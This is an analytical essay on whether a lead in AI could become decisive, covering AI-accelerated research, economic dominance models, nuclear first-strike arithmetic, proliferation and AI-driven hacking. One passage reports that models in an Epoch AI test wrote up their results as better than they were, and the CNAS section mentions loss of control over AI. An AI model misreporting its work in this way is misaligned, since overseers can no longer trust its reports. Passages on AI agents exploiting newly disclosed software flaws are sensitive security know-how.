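METR tentatively guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, which would put m at roughly 1.7. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. With m at 1.7, a six-month lead is worth about ten months of progress at the ordinary pace. Even that estimate assumes followers get no help from AI, but they have models only a few months older than the leader's.

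Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But Anthropic's own statements have moved in the same direction as METR's estimate. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

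By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, plausibly because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

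The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that each gain in speed will produce the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR looked for reasons why it might not and found no clear bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns so far. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion.) But the faster pace has lasted only about a year, and a slowdown like the one in the third row of the table might not show up until later.

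OpenAI also reports heavy use of AI in its research. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, its researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol at every stage of development, and the amount of text the AI produces per researcher has more than doubled. But use can grow without a matching growth in progress. Anthropic said in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its research, but that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that most people he met at frontier laboratories now wrote code entirely through AI.

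Models do much worse when they have to come up with new ideas themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one people had recently published. The models had never seen the human technique, which lets an AI teach itself from its earlier mistakes. They had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement, and the models' write-ups made their results sound better than they were.

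This result is compatible with METR's. Faster coding and experiments can double a laboratory's pace while people still supply most of the new ideas, but they can't multiply it by ten. If a tenth of the work must still go at the old speed and the rest depends on it, the whole can't go more than ten times as fast, even if AI does the other nine tenths instantly. For m to be 10 or more, AI would have to take over nearly everything, including the kind of invention it failed at in Epoch's test. That test covered only one technique, though, and newer models may do better.

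### Does knowledge stay with the leader?

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson have argued for years over whether an intelligence explosion would happen inside one project or across the whole economy. Yudkowsky begins his paper by asking why the most advanced country doesn't keep pulling away from the others, if knowledge helps people produce more knowledge. The reason is that knowledge crosses borders. When Yudkowsky wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by 3, because China could easily import what others had already learned.

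Early humans and chimpanzees had no such exchange. The genetic changes that improved human brains never reached chimpanzees, which fell further behind. Whether a lead in AI grows therefore depends on whether advances spread between rival projects, as they do between countries, or stay within one project, as those genetic changes stayed within the human line.

In Yudkowsky's extreme case of a local takeoff, there are few leading projects, they publish little, and their AIs differ so much that an improvement to one is useless to another. The first project to find the decisive improvement could then turn a seven-day lead into lasting control over its competitors. At the other extreme, AIs are similar enough to exchange improvements, inventors earn more by selling an innovation than by keeping it, and latecomers catch up cheaply. The world economy then takes off as a whole, and no part of it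 can take off alone. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson expected the few methods that worked to displace the rest, which would make AIs more alike.

Yudkowsky leaned towards the local case, mainly because he expected the returns to self-improvement to be enormous. If a simple trick gave its finder superintelligence within five seconds, no rival would find it in the same five seconds, however freely everyone normally shared ideas. He admitted that this example was too extreme to be plausible. He also conceded that open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, which had made Hanson's view more credible to him.

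Hanson has been right so far about similarity, because companies quickly reproduce one another's methods and can distil one another's models. Yudkowsky was closer on secrecy, because the few leading firms keep much of their research to themselves. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If that is correct, rivals still lack some knowledge that would help them.

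A leader could keep more of its knowledge to itself by not selling its best models, but it would give up revenue. How long it could afford this depends on its investors or its government. Kokotajlo thought that a leading project could survive for about five years on money from these sources.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A leader could also pull ahead economically. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by growing faster than everyone else.

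In recent history this has been hard because growth has been roughly exponential. Two economies that both grow by 3 per cent a year keep the same relative size for ever. AGI could change that by letting a country turn output directly into more labour, in the form of computers and robots, which would then produce more output. A larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one. A simple equation covers both cases:

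dY/dt = aY^(1+φ)

The growth rate is aY^φ, where Y is output, a is a constant and φ is the strength of the feedback from size to growth. If φ is 0, every economy grows at the same rate. With a = 1, economies that start at sizes 2 and 1 reach 2.98 and 1.49 by t = 0.4, so the ratio is still two to one.

If φ is 1, the solution is Y = Y₀/(1 − aY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting size. By t = 0.4, the same two economies have reached 10 and 1.67. The larger is six times the size of the smaller, and its share of their joint output has risen from 67 to 86 per cent. At t = 0.5, the larger economy's size becomes infinite in the formula, which is impossible, so the equation can apply only until energy, land or something else runs short. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

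The equation also leaves out all contact between the two economies. With trade, the larger trading bloc grows faster. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other countries traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already have that much. Davidson thinks the United States might pass half on its own if it led in AI, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A comparable rise in the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's would take the American share to about 70 per cent.

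Cutting off trade would be expensive at first. No country can make advanced chips by itself, and the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print them. But a country whose economy doubled every year might accept a temporary loss, or threaten to cut off trade to negotiate better terms.

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. American AI might be far ahead, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are elsewhere. American companies would compete to sell their AI's advice to German manufacturers, for example, and the robots built with that advice would be in Germany, where others could take them apart and copy them. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban many profitable sales. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort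 to stop diffusion. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power in the United States might also try it.

In a discussion of the essay, Kokotajlo objected that a fast enough leader could ignore diffusion. Rivals' engineers would still need months to take apart a new product and copy it, while the leader's technology advanced a hundred times faster than normal, so each copy would be obsolete by the time it was ready. Spying would become harder too, because no human would know the important secrets. He thought a country with a lead of only six months might outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

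Davidson replied that copying should speed up as much as inventing if the followers have capable AI too. Kokotajlo answered that AI six months behind the leader's would be hopelessly outclassed during an intelligence explosion. Davidson accepted that the gap could be very large, perhaps comparable to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. But he expected software to eventually improve more slowly. Followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's, and they would have time to catch up if factories and robots still needed years to multiply.

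They still disagree, mostly about how fast physical industry can grow. Davidson agreed that a leader could outgrow everyone else if it could gain more than half of the world's useful machinery within those six months. But he doubted that machinery would multiply so fast, and pointed out that companies such as ASML could demand a large share of the profits or work with a rival instead.

### RAND's model of economic dominance

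*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models the same question with two blocs, a leader and a follower. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback keeps widening, so that the follower cannot realistically restore the balance in time to matter.

The model tracks the gaps between the blocs in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in computing hardware. Better AI encourages wider use, and experience from use improves the AI. Higher income pays for more hardware, which allows wider use again. Pulling the other way, followers copy technology and build data centres of their own. With plentiful hardware, and once the initial head start is over, the core of the model comes down to two equations (in simplified notation):

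dT/dt = pT + bD

dD/dt = cT + qD

T is the leader's advantage in technology and D its advantage in deployment, both on a logarithmic scale. b and c measure how much each advantage adds to the other. If p and q are both negative, each advantage would fade by itself, but together they end up growing if bc is larger than pq. For example, if p and q are −0.2 and b and c are 0.3, each advantage alone would shrink by about a fifth a year, but together they end up growing by about a tenth a year. If p is positive, the technology advantage grows by itself, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion.

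Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values and head starts of 3 to 24 months. After 20 years, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's in about half of the runs, while the gap tended to close in roughly a fifth. Longer head starts made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the gap closed. Sytsma's essay *Decisive Economic Advantage*, which has the same title as the report, puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 without one.

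These shares depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew his values, so they are not probabilities for the real world. He let p vary evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which built an intelligence explosion into about 62 per cent of the runs. Of those roughly 2,500 runs, 1,942 (nearly four in five) reached the hundredfold gap, compared with only 82 (about one in twenty) of the other 1,500 or so. Almost all of those 82 depended on the leader reinvesting its income in hardware. The model therefore supports the claim that a lead can compound without an intelligence explosion, but under Sytsma's assumptions such a lead rarely becomes extreme within 20 years.

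The top of the range for p also rests on a guess about diffusion. Sytsma uses an earlier estimate that automated research would make software progress three to six times as fast, and takes four as a midpoint. He assumes that half of software progress matters for the quality of a bloc's technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up lasts as a gap between the blocs after copying and leaks. Nobody has measured how much of the speed-up would last. Followers have stayed a few months behind for several years, with no clear trend, which suggests that so far the technology gap has neither compounded nor closed by itself.

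How much a follower can do about the gap depends on what causes it. Sytsma simulated a strong package of measures, such as tight limits on the leader's access to hardware, which the follower began once the leader's income was five times its own. The package prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 per cent of those with one. Weaker measures taken early often worked better than strong ones taken late, so a follower has reason to act before it is sure it is losing.

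Sytsma assumes that AGI can replace human labour completely and that its owners can keep it under control. The model includes only two blocs, so it leaves out alliances and third countries that sell to both sides. It also measures dominance only by income, though a follower with a hundredth of the leader's income could still have nuclear weapons.

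## Could an AI lead defeat a nuclear-armed rival?

Even a much poorer country can destroy its rival's cities if some of its nuclear weapons survive a surprise attack. To dominate such a country, the leader in AI would have to destroy or block nearly all of those weapons at once. Against a great power, that would probably take a lead of several years, much longer than today's gaps, unless the leader found a single weak point that let it disable the whole arsenal.

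### The case that superintelligence beats deterrence

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest version of the claim in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give its owner billions of automated scientists and engineers, enough to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology such as guided bombs, stealth and tank sights. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 31 tanks and 292 lives, while Iraq lost over 3,000 tanks and between 20,000 and 50,000 lives.

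Aschenbrenner thinks a lead in superintelligence would be "decisive enough even to preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent". In his scenario, better sensors would find the quietest submarines and the mobile missile launchers. Millions of mouse-sized drones would cross the border unnoticed and sabotage nuclear forces, and superhuman hacking might shut down the rest of the adversary's military. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. AI might also invent something new, such as a way to switch off warheads from a distance. He believes a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance, and finds it plausible that a few months would be enough if the intelligence explosion were fast.

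Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find, but they are slow to replace. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines and to use them until late in this century. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, imagine that by 2030 AI has made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. By 2040, the technology would be where the old pace would have put it in 2130. Before the last Columbia-class submarine went on its first patrol, sensing technology would already be fifty years past the level once expected at the end of that submarine's service.

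The paper assumes the tenfold speed-up, but it does describe a way AI could help. Superconducting sensors can pick up the magnetic trace of a metal hull, and they would be much easier to use at sea if they worked at higher temperatures. AI shows some promise in the search for suitable materials, though it had produced no confirmed breakthrough by February 2026.

The Gulf War is a weaker precedent than it looks, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and coalition aircraft hunted its mobile Scud launchers for weeks without a single confirmed kill. The victory still persuaded many American officers that they would soon be able to see everything on a battlefield. *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2025), a review of RAND researcher Edward Geist's book of the same name, repeats a 1996 prediction by the head of the US Air Force that it would become possible in the first quarter of the 21st century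 to find and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. Mobile launchers can still hide now that this period has ended.

### Why a disarming strike is so hard

The political scientist James Fearon replies to claims like Aschenbrenner's in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Before nuclear weapons, an attacker had to defeat an army to reach the people behind it. A nuclear state can destroy cities without winning a battle first. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon argues that AI would change this only if it made possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence.

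Hacking looks like the easiest way to disarm a rival, since the attacker wouldn't have to find any submarines. Fearon proposes "air-gapping" nuclear systems more rigorously, which means cutting every connection between them and outside networks. Some orders must still travel by radio, but he thinks strong encryption and printed tables of random codes could protect them. Even a successful hack of the command system would probably block launches only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before engineers restored control.

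Randomness protects against prediction. If a general tosses a coin in private to choose between two plans, no AI can predict the choice before the order goes out. A submarine captain could choose a patrol route the same way, and a hypersonic missile could change course at random on its way to a target.

A physical strike would have to work the first time. The attacker would need to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment, using thousands of sensors, missiles and people. Engineers can improve an air traffic system through years of use, but nobody can rehearse an attack on Russia's whole arsenal. The attacker could only simulate it, using assumptions about Russian forces that might be wrong. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success, and a president who ordered the strike would be risking American cities on that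 estimate.

Perfect missile defence wouldn't be enough either, because bombs don't have to arrive by missile. Smugglers get huge volumes of drugs across borders, and might be able to bring in small nuclear devices too. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. Fearon passes on a suggestion that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Enemy submarines couldn't follow them there, though a lake is a much smaller area to search or bombard.

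Some of these remedies would be dangerous. Someone might find or steal a bomb hidden in a foreign city, and a frightened government might let its forces launch with less human control. Horowitz (2026) expects nuclear states with less confidence in their second strike to be more likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation.

### What more computing can't solve

More data might not reveal where a rival's nuclear weapons are. Lin summarises two reasons from Geist's book. First, the data may be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies plant false information. Second, a computer then needs a theory of which data to ignore, and it can't get that theory from the same data it is trying to judge.

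Geist's other reason is computational complexity, or how fast the work grows as a problem gets larger. Suppose two sensors each detect 20 objects, and a computer must decide which detections belong together. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to pair them. A computer can quickly find the best pairing for two sensors, but nobody knows a method that is always fast for three or more. Each new sensor rules out some false pictures of the battlefield but adds to the computing needed, and the answer is useless if it arrives after the launchers have moved.

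*What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (Geist and Moon, 2025) applies the same approach to AGI in general, looking for limits in computational complexity and the laws of physics. These limits exist but may be too high to help. In the online discussion *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter replied that an AI could know far less than everything and still far exceed human ability. The commenter's example was an AI that could do the work of 10 trillion unusually smart people, each thinking 100 times as fast as a human.

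Lin, who admires Geist's book, also points out two limits to the complexity argument. The argument applies to the worst case, and real battlefields may be easier. Finding a nearly optimal solution can also take far less computing than finding the best one. But a nearly optimal solution may not be good enough for a disarming strike, because an AI that located 95 per cent of 300 launchers would miss 15.

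The defender could also make the problem harder on purpose. It knows its own forces better than the attacker does and can test countermeasures against simulated attacks. When radar exposed bombers, air forces flew lower, jammed the radar and scattered strips of metal to confuse it. Geist expects AI to be most useful for this kind of deception, and calls AI systems that spread confusion "fog-of-war machines". He argues that forces still avoid detection through mobility, ambiguity and complicated terrain, despite great advances in surveillance, according to another review of the book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025).

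### The arithmetic of a first strike

Suppose a country keeps n retaliatory weapons in separate places, and an attacker has a probability p of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is pⁿ.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | 10 weapons | 100 weapons | 300 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |

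An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each weapon would leave at least one of the 300 intact 19 times out of 20. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all, it could miss each weapon only about once in 5,800 attempts.

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how valuable victory must be before such an attack breaks even:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

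Here π is the probability that the strike disarms the rival, D is the damage if it fails, and I is a loss the attacker suffers either way. If I is small, a strike with a 37 per cent chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least 1.7 times the damage from retaliation. At 5 per cent, the prize must be worth 19 times the damage, which is hard to imagine when the damage is the loss of dozens of cities. At 90 per cent, a prize worth a ninth of the damage is enough.

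Missile defence improves the attacker's odds. Fearon considers a first strike and a perfect defence separately, but an attacker could combine imperfect versions of both. If the strike has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each weapon and interceptors stop nine out of ten survivors, each weapon has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting through. The attacker's chance of escaping all retaliation from 300 weapons then rises from 5 per cent with the strike alone to 74 per cent. The real figure would be lower, because one surviving missile can carry several warheads and many decoys.

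A ruthless attacker might also accept some retaliation. Without missile defence, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at most three of the 300 weapons survive. Few governments would knowingly accept the loss of three cities in order to win, but one that expected to lose everything otherwise might.

The independence assumption matters even more. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that all 300 weapons depend on the same flawed launch software, and that the attacker can use the flaw to block every launch until it has destroyed them. The attacker's chance of success is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 33 per cent, instead of 5. Building another 300 weapons with the same software would reduce this only to 30 per cent. The country would do better to give its forces different software and separate ways to receive orders. British missile submarines, for example, carry a handwritten letter from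 the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government.

Shared causes of failure can hurt the attacker too. If its AI mistakes one kind of decoy for a launcher, it may miss dozens of real launchers at once. A spy who learns the date could ruin the whole attack.

### Where the case for deterrence is weak

An air gap doesn't protect against the people inside it. Fearon considers an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers who run a nuclear command system, or even a country's leaders, and says he is "not sure what could be done in that case". He adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems in such a world. But an attacker could instead recruit people with money and threats, as intelligence services already do, and a few technicians who maintain the launch software might be enough to create the common flaw in the example above. Rules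 that require two people to approve an action make this harder, though an AI that could study thousands of employees might find two who would cooperate.

A superintelligence might also use a method nobody has thought of. Fearon compares such arguments to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If AI can do anything physics allows, he says, no policy can protect against it and there is little left to discuss. This is a fair complaint about planning, but it doesn't make surprises less likely. In 1930, a list of known ways to destroy a city would have left out nuclear fission, which scientists discovered in 1938. Even so, turning fission into a bomb took several years and a vast industrial effort.

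An attacker cannot test a complete strike in advance, which is a strong argument against one, but it could test parts of it. During the Cold War, American submarines sometimes followed Soviet missile submarines for weeks. A state that followed every enemy submarine for a year would know, without firing at any, that it could find them. It would still not know whether it could sink them all within minutes, or what else the enemy had hidden.

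Fearon's remedies also take time, and a government has to know that it needs them. If a rival secretly discovered a new way to track submarines, a country that relied on them would not hurry to put bombs in other places, and it would be too late if the country found out only when it began to lose submarines in a war.

### From better technology to more power

A leader that couldn't disarm its rival could still gain what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls "subnuclear dominance", for example through a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. States without nuclear weapons would have little protection, but a nuclear state could still resist on matters it considered vital. Fearon compares war between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the prize may therefore beat the stronger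 side. China could lose every conventional battle over Taiwan and still frighten the United States into stopping.

Fearon expects AI to favour defenders in ordinary land war, because attackers have to cross ground where better sensors and weapons can find and hit them. He also thinks hacking could discourage attacks, since no commander could be sure the army's own systems would work. A large lead in hacking could instead encourage attacks if only one side's systems were safe.

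*Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes of CNAS, takes a wider view of power. It identifies five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China, in either direction:

- Faster economic growth and greater productive capacity could pay for larger forces, but wealth alone doesn't make a nuclear state safe to invade.
- Consolidated influence over the global information environment could help a country win allies, for example if people everywhere relied on its AI for news.
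- New military capabilities are the only one of the five that could threaten an arsenal directly.
- Large-scale misalignment or loss of control could turn the leader's best systems against it.
- Downstream political effects could weaken the leader from within, for instance if mass unemployment divided its society.

According to CNAS, AGI adds to a country's power only if it can do specific useful tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. CNAS also advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China builds it first, so the leader's success would give its rival a reason to try harder to catch up.

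Armed forces are often slow to use what others have invented. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz explained this with adoption-capacity theory, under which the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation must change to use it. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, but by 1941 the United States and Japan had learned to fight with them more effectively. AI software is cheap to copy, so organisational change may be the larger obstacle. A follower with slightly older AI and a more flexible army could then get more out of the technology than the leader.

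Senior American officials and experts told Pruet and colleagues much the same. Many said adoption was the decisive factor, and Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared a military that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

China's armed forces have similar trouble. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), reviews more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in journals with ties to the Chinese military. The articles are enthusiastic about using AI to find and hit targets faster, but they also describe scarce data, inadequate algorithms and commanders who know too little about AI. The Chinese leadership wants a world-class military by the middle of the century, a slow timetable compared with Aschenbrenner's forecast. Wang and colleagues acknowledge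 that journal articles may not reflect what units do.

War can speed up adoption. Ukraine's army rebuilt much of its way of fighting around drones within a few years because it had to. AGI might also help an army reorganise, and robots would need less training than soldiers. But someone must still build the robots, and commanders must trust them with a task no one has ever tried.

### How large a lead, and for how long?

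The coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in the Gulf War was enough to defeat a conventional army. Disarming a great power is harder, so it would presumably take at least as large a lead. In the earlier example of a six-month lead, AI research at ten times the ordinary pace put the leader five years ahead. To get 25 years ahead in the same six months, the leader would need to do research at fifty times the ordinary pace. METR's evidence suggests that AI has so far less than doubled the pace of research at Anthropic.

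The leader also needs time to build what its AI designs. Suppose AI takes one year to design a network of undersea sensors, and the navy needs three more to build and install it. A follower six months behind would have the same design two and a half years before the network was ready. It could then work out what the sensors would detect and change how its submarines operated. The leader would need a lead of more than three years to finish the network before the follower had the design.

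If robot factories could build the network in one year, a lead of just over a year would be enough. Aschenbrenner's "couple years" therefore depends on very fast manufacturing as well as superintelligence. He expects such factories, but no industry has yet worked this fast.

Cyberattacks need no new factories, so they offer the best chance to an AI leader that is only months ahead. The leader would have to find a flaw that affects its rival's whole arsenal, then destroy the weapons before the rival recovered from the cyberattack. A worried government could reduce the danger within weeks by sending more submarines to sea and delivering codes by hand.

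The present lag of four to seven months in hacking ability is therefore almost certainly too short for a disarming strike on the United States, Russia or China. A lead of three years or more might be enough if it brought decades of technical progress and the rival didn't notice the preparations in time. With a lead of one or two years, the result would depend mainly on the speed of the leader's factories and on hidden flaws in the rival's command system. A small arsenal like North Korea's would be easier to destroy, but North Korea could still bombard Seoul with conventional missiles after losing all its nuclear weapons.

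## What happens when many states and groups gain dangerous capabilities?

As more states and groups become able to cause a catastrophe, the chance grows that one of them will, deliberately or by mistake. Fearon, who doubts that AI would let anyone disarm a great power, thinks the spread of such capabilities is the main danger. How much the risk grows depends on who gains them and how quickly everyone else can build defences.

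### How risk grows with the number of holders

If each of n holders of a capability independently has a probability p of using it catastrophically in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so that year is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance for each holder | 10 holders | 100 holders | 1,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |

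If the number of holders rises tenfold, each must become about ten times as careful to keep the total risk the same.

Nuclear weapons give a rough idea of p for states. Since the bombing of Nagasaki, nuclear states have had these weapons for a combined total of about 500 years, and none has used one in war. If p were 0.6 per cent, the chance of no state using one in that time would have been only 5 per cent. A p of 0.1 per cent fits the record well, and so does a much lower one. But the record covers only governments, which knew how much damage retaliation would do to them. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) points out that, as far as anyone knows, no group outside government has ever had a nuclear weapon.

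Later holders may be less careful than the first ones. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them. Threats of punishment don't stop them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried to get nuclear and biological weapons. An estimate of p based on governments would be far too low for such a group.

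The formula underestimates the total risk when holders' individual risks differ, even if the average is right. Suppose 999 holders each have a yearly chance of 0.01 per cent and one fanatical group has a chance of 50 per cent. The true total is 55 per cent, but putting the average into the formula gives 45 per cent.

The formula can overstate or understate the risk because it assumes that holders act independently. If the same events push many holders towards an attack, attacks come in clusters, and the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives. In the extreme case, 1,000 holders would all attack in the same year or not at all, and the yearly risk would be 0.1 per cent instead of 63 per cent, though the attack would be far worse. Bostrom expects one spectacular attack to give other people the idea, which would increase the number of attacks without changing the chance of the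 first. Two hostile states might each become more willing to strike once the other had the weapon, so p could rise with n, but p could also fall if they deterred each other.

### Offence and defence

The damage a state or group can do with a new capability depends on the offence-defence balance, which is the cost of attacking with a technology relative to the cost of defending against it. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to defeat $1 million of defences, the balance is three to one in the defender's favour.

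This ratio can change as both sides spend more, even if neither gets better technology. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) illustrates this with a wall along a border. A wall along half the border is of little use because the attacker can go round it, so doubling its length much more than doubles its value. France's Maginot Line didn't cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940.

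Their model of hacking works in a similar way. A program contains N flaws, of which the attacker finds A at random and the defender finds D. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, known as zero days. As long as neither side has found every flaw, the expected number of zero days is:

A × (N − D) / N

If a program has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find 10, the attacker can expect to have 9 zero days, or flaws the defender hasn't found. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect 25. The number falls back to 9 when each finds 90, and to zero when each finds all 100. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better AI tools as an increase in effort, so these tools could make software less safe for some years and then much safer.

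The model leaves out the new flaws that programmers add all the time. To win in the long run, defenders have to find flaws faster than new ones appear. The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If attackers and defenders use similar AI tools, they may find many of the same flaws, which helps defenders.

Proliferation adds attackers. Suppose the defender has found 50 of the 100 flaws, and each attacker finds only 5. One attacker can expect 2.5 of those 5 to be zero days, flaws the defender has missed. Twenty attackers searching independently would together find about 32 of the 50 zero days. If all twenty used the same model and found the same 5 flaws, they could still expect only 2.5 zero days between them. The spread of one popular open-weight model may therefore be less dangerous than the spread of many different ones, at least in this respect.

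Some weapons never reach the stage that favours defence. If a defender fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of success, an average of one missile gets through in an attack of 10, and 10 get through in an attack of 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could ever block every path with interceptors, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. Drones might be able to do it, because they can hover and coordinate, and each can stop several attackers.

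Easier attack doesn't necessarily make states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In the model, states do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because they build large forces and still fight large wars. When offence has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quick and small. With nuclear weapons or pathogens, though, even a quick war could kill millions.

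### Computers and disease

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest network without human help. The network had stronger security than the one Claude Mythos Preview beat in April, and its designers had not planted a way in. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

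The conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The tests therefore show what the models could do for someone who had bypassed their safeguards and was attacking a company with an undefended network.

Defenders can patch a flaw once they know about it, and copies of the patch cost almost nothing. But a patch takes time to reach users, and attackers can use it to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this on the web browser Firefox, which has about 200 million users. Its developer, Mozilla, publishes fixes before it ships them in an update. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 identified the flaws from these fixes and built working attacks on six recent releases,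 for about $1,000 each. Opening a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer and steal saved passwords.

Finding more flaws can make users less safe for a while if developers publish fixes faster than they deliver them. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it, so the model leaves out the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it. Developers can also shorten this delay, for example by shipping the update on the day they publish the fix.

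Criminals are already using the gap. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz's newsletter, describes an attack that began on 31 August. One person used a few hundred AI agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, to attack print-management software whose flaws had become public four days earlier. The agents broke into the first victim's systems in under four hours. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 victims, half of them schools, in 48 countries. In another case seven weeks later, attackers began trying to exploit two flaws in PHP, a programming language most websites use, about 12 hours before a fix came out.

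Defending people against disease is slower than defending computers, which can also be restored from backups. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work, but their wall example suggests the problem. To close every gap, a defender would have to protect nearly everyone, and protection has to reach each person physically. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed extraordinarily fast, came into general use about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and much of the world waited another year.

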